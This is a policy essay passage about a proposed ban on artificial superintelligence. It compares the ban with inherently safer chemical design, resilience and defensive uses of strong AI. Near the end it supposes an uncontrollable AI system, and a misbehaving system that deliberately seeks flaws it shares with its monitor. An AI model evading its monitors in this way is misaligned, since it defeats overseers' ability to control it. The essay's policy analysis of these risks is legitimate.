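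Supporters therefore want a universal rule. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, states the aim of preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors' summary also includes export controls. A universal rule would answer the objection in principle, but it needs a way to check that other countries comply, and the domestic pause would begin before any agreement existed. Large training runs are fairly visible, but more efficient methods would give developers more reason to hide smaller ones.

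Inherently safer design works best when it is chosen early, which favours the supporters of building narrower AI or none. Companies seldom change a chemical process once they have built the plant, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. In September a group of AI pioneers warned that the "window for action may close" once AI begins to improve itself (Olson, Axios, 2026). GovAI thinks that such a feedback loop might compress years of progress into months, which would leave little time for a new law.

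It is late to apply inherently safer design to AI systems that already exist. Companies have spent heavily on general models and built their products around them, so banning today's models would be expensive, like making a refinery change its catalyst. Rules for the next generation would cost much less. But deciding early has a drawback, because designers know least about a technology before they build it. A temporary pause handles that uncertainty better than a permanent ban, because Congress could revise it as evidence came in.

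Kletz did not want large inventories of hazardous chemicals banned. He trusted good design and operation to control them where a plant needed them, so opponents of the bill could fairly claim that he would have sided with them. The supporters' best answer is that his confidence depended on protections with a track record, such as valves that engineers could test and whose failure rates they knew. Sanders argues that AI companies' own leaders admit they are losing control of what they build, and that it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. If he is right, superintelligence lacks the kind of proven protections Kletz relied on, though many of the systems that the precursor list would cover more or less have them.

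### Resilience, and strong AI as a defence

Some researchers think the argument puts too much weight on the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the transformation will go only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise industry leaders for ignoring that limit, and some of the industry's strongest opponents for also seeing AI as all-powerful and so concentrating on slowing it down.

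They want a broad range of defences and call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected of them. Building resilience might include repairing software flaws faster or preparing hospitals to cope with an unusual outbreak. A chemical engineer would compare this to building houses further from the plant and training the local fire brigade, which reduces the damage but leaves the hazard as large as before.

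The argument for resilience rests largely on a forecast that highly capable models will remain widely available. If they do, a ban or a guarded server protects people only from the developers who accept it, while a hospital that can handle an outbreak can do so whoever caused it. Resilience therefore avoids the problem of risk transfer, which is its main advantage over a national ban. It would do little against a loss of control so complete that nobody could recover from it, which is the case the ban's supporters care about most.

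Kapoor and colleagues think AI is further from automating its own research than many forecasts assume. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Anthropic's figures don't contradict this, because a system can complete many well-defined tasks and still fail at an open-ended project. But Kapoor and colleagues' case depends on people having time to adapt. They accept that slowing the pace of change can give people that time, and object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

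Others argue that society needs strong AI to protect itself, because if criminals or hostile governments have systems that find software flaws, defenders without equally good ones will patch too slowly. The research organisation RAND has recommended that the United States keep its options open on the way to superintelligence, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*. The plan aims to secure the country's advantage, but it also includes emergency plans, tools for seeing who has how much computing power, and technology for verifying agreements, which would be just as useful to people who want a ban. Jack Clark, the newsletter's writer, is a co-founder of Anthropic and so has an interest in the outcome.

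The defensive argument is strongest for computer security, where the precursor list might well ban a defender's best tool along with the attacker's. Supporters can answer that a universal rule would keep such tools from both sides, but it would not remove the capable models whose weights are already public.

The argument is weaker when the threat is an AI system that its own developers can't control. A second system that monitors it is an added protection, but the two may have the same defect if the same company trained them by similar methods. An attacker or a misbehaving system could also deliberately look for shared flaws.
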